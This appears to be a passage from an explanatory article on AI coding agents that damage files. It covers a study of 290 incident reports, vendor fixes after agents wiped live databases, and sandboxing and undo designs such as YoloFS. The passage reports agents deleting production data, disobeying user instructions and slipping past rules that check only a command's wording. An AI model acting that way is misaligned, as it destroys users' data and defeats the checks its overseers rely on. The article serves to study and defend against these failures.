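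Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The misuse in a single report could have several causes.

| Cause | Reports, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Product's protections failed to stop the action | 147 |
| Product's fixed policy was too loose or too strict | 130 |
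| User had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| Agent didn't follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| Approval prompt didn't make the effects clear | 31 |

Failed protections appear in the reports nearly twice as often as automatic approval. Many of these failures involved rules that checked a command's wording instead of its effect on files. Because the categories overlap, missing restrictions can't be cleanly separated from overridden ones, but the reports don't support blaming users for most of the problems.

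These counts can't show how risky automatic approval is. It appears in 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts off, but that similarity doesn't mean it adds no danger. The reports cover 13 products over two years, many don't describe harm to a user, and people don't always say which settings they had on. Nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident, and people are more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a refusal that prevented one.

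### Tightening after the failures

Some developers say they would delegate more to agents that were restricted or easier to oversee. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. In two-thirds of the 175 usable answers, developers asked for more reliable work, and in 59% they asked for limits on what the agent could do, a clearer view of its actions, or a way to undo them.

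On 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that it had extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software. Abdelwahab says the delay also covers backups and that the company will reconsider how it presents the different types of token. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's documentation now describes separate databases as the normal arrangement, so work in the editor doesn't directly change live data.

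One remedy, separate databases, keeps live data out of the agent's ordinary reach. The other, a delay, lets the agent request the deletion but keeps the data recoverable, which provides the safe stopping point that software often lacks. The delay also reduces the agent's usefulness only slightly, since the customer normally doesn't need the data deleted immediately.

Other companies have removed dangerous commands. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, announced that version 8 of Prisma, a toolkit for working with databases, would have no reset command because agents kept wiping live databases. Like withholding any tool, removing the command protects the data only if the agent has no other way to delete it. Madden was also promoting his company's new release.

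Anthropic has tightened some permissions that its users had loosened. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends standing rules broad enough to let it run any program, including those for Python, and sends the commands they covered to the classifier. Narrow rules stay in force. The change can take effect partway through a job, but the broad rules return as soon as the user switches to another mode.

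InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that, besides using the classifier, Anthropic argues for fixed limits on files, network access and where code runs, and that it revised its designs after some of these limits failed. Amazon sells AgentCore Policy, a rule-based gate that runs outside other companies' agents and checks their tool calls. All these companies profit when customers trust agents with more work, so their safety claims need independent tests.

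Zhong and colleagues built a more general form of undo, called YoloFS. It holds every change an agent makes to files in a separate area until the user accepts it, and prompts the user during the task only about access that can't be undone, such as reading a password. The rules apply to the files themselves, so an agent can't get round them by rewording a command. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, and users had fewer decisions to make with it. In 11 other tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, the changes were still in the separate area, where the user could reject them.

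Undoing an agent's actions can't make a leaked password secret again, and a time limit on undoing them, such as Railway's, helps only if someone notices the damage before it expires. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% had not noticed at all. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour delay would have given him ample time. If an agent deleted an archive that nobody opened for a month, the owner would find out too late to restore it.
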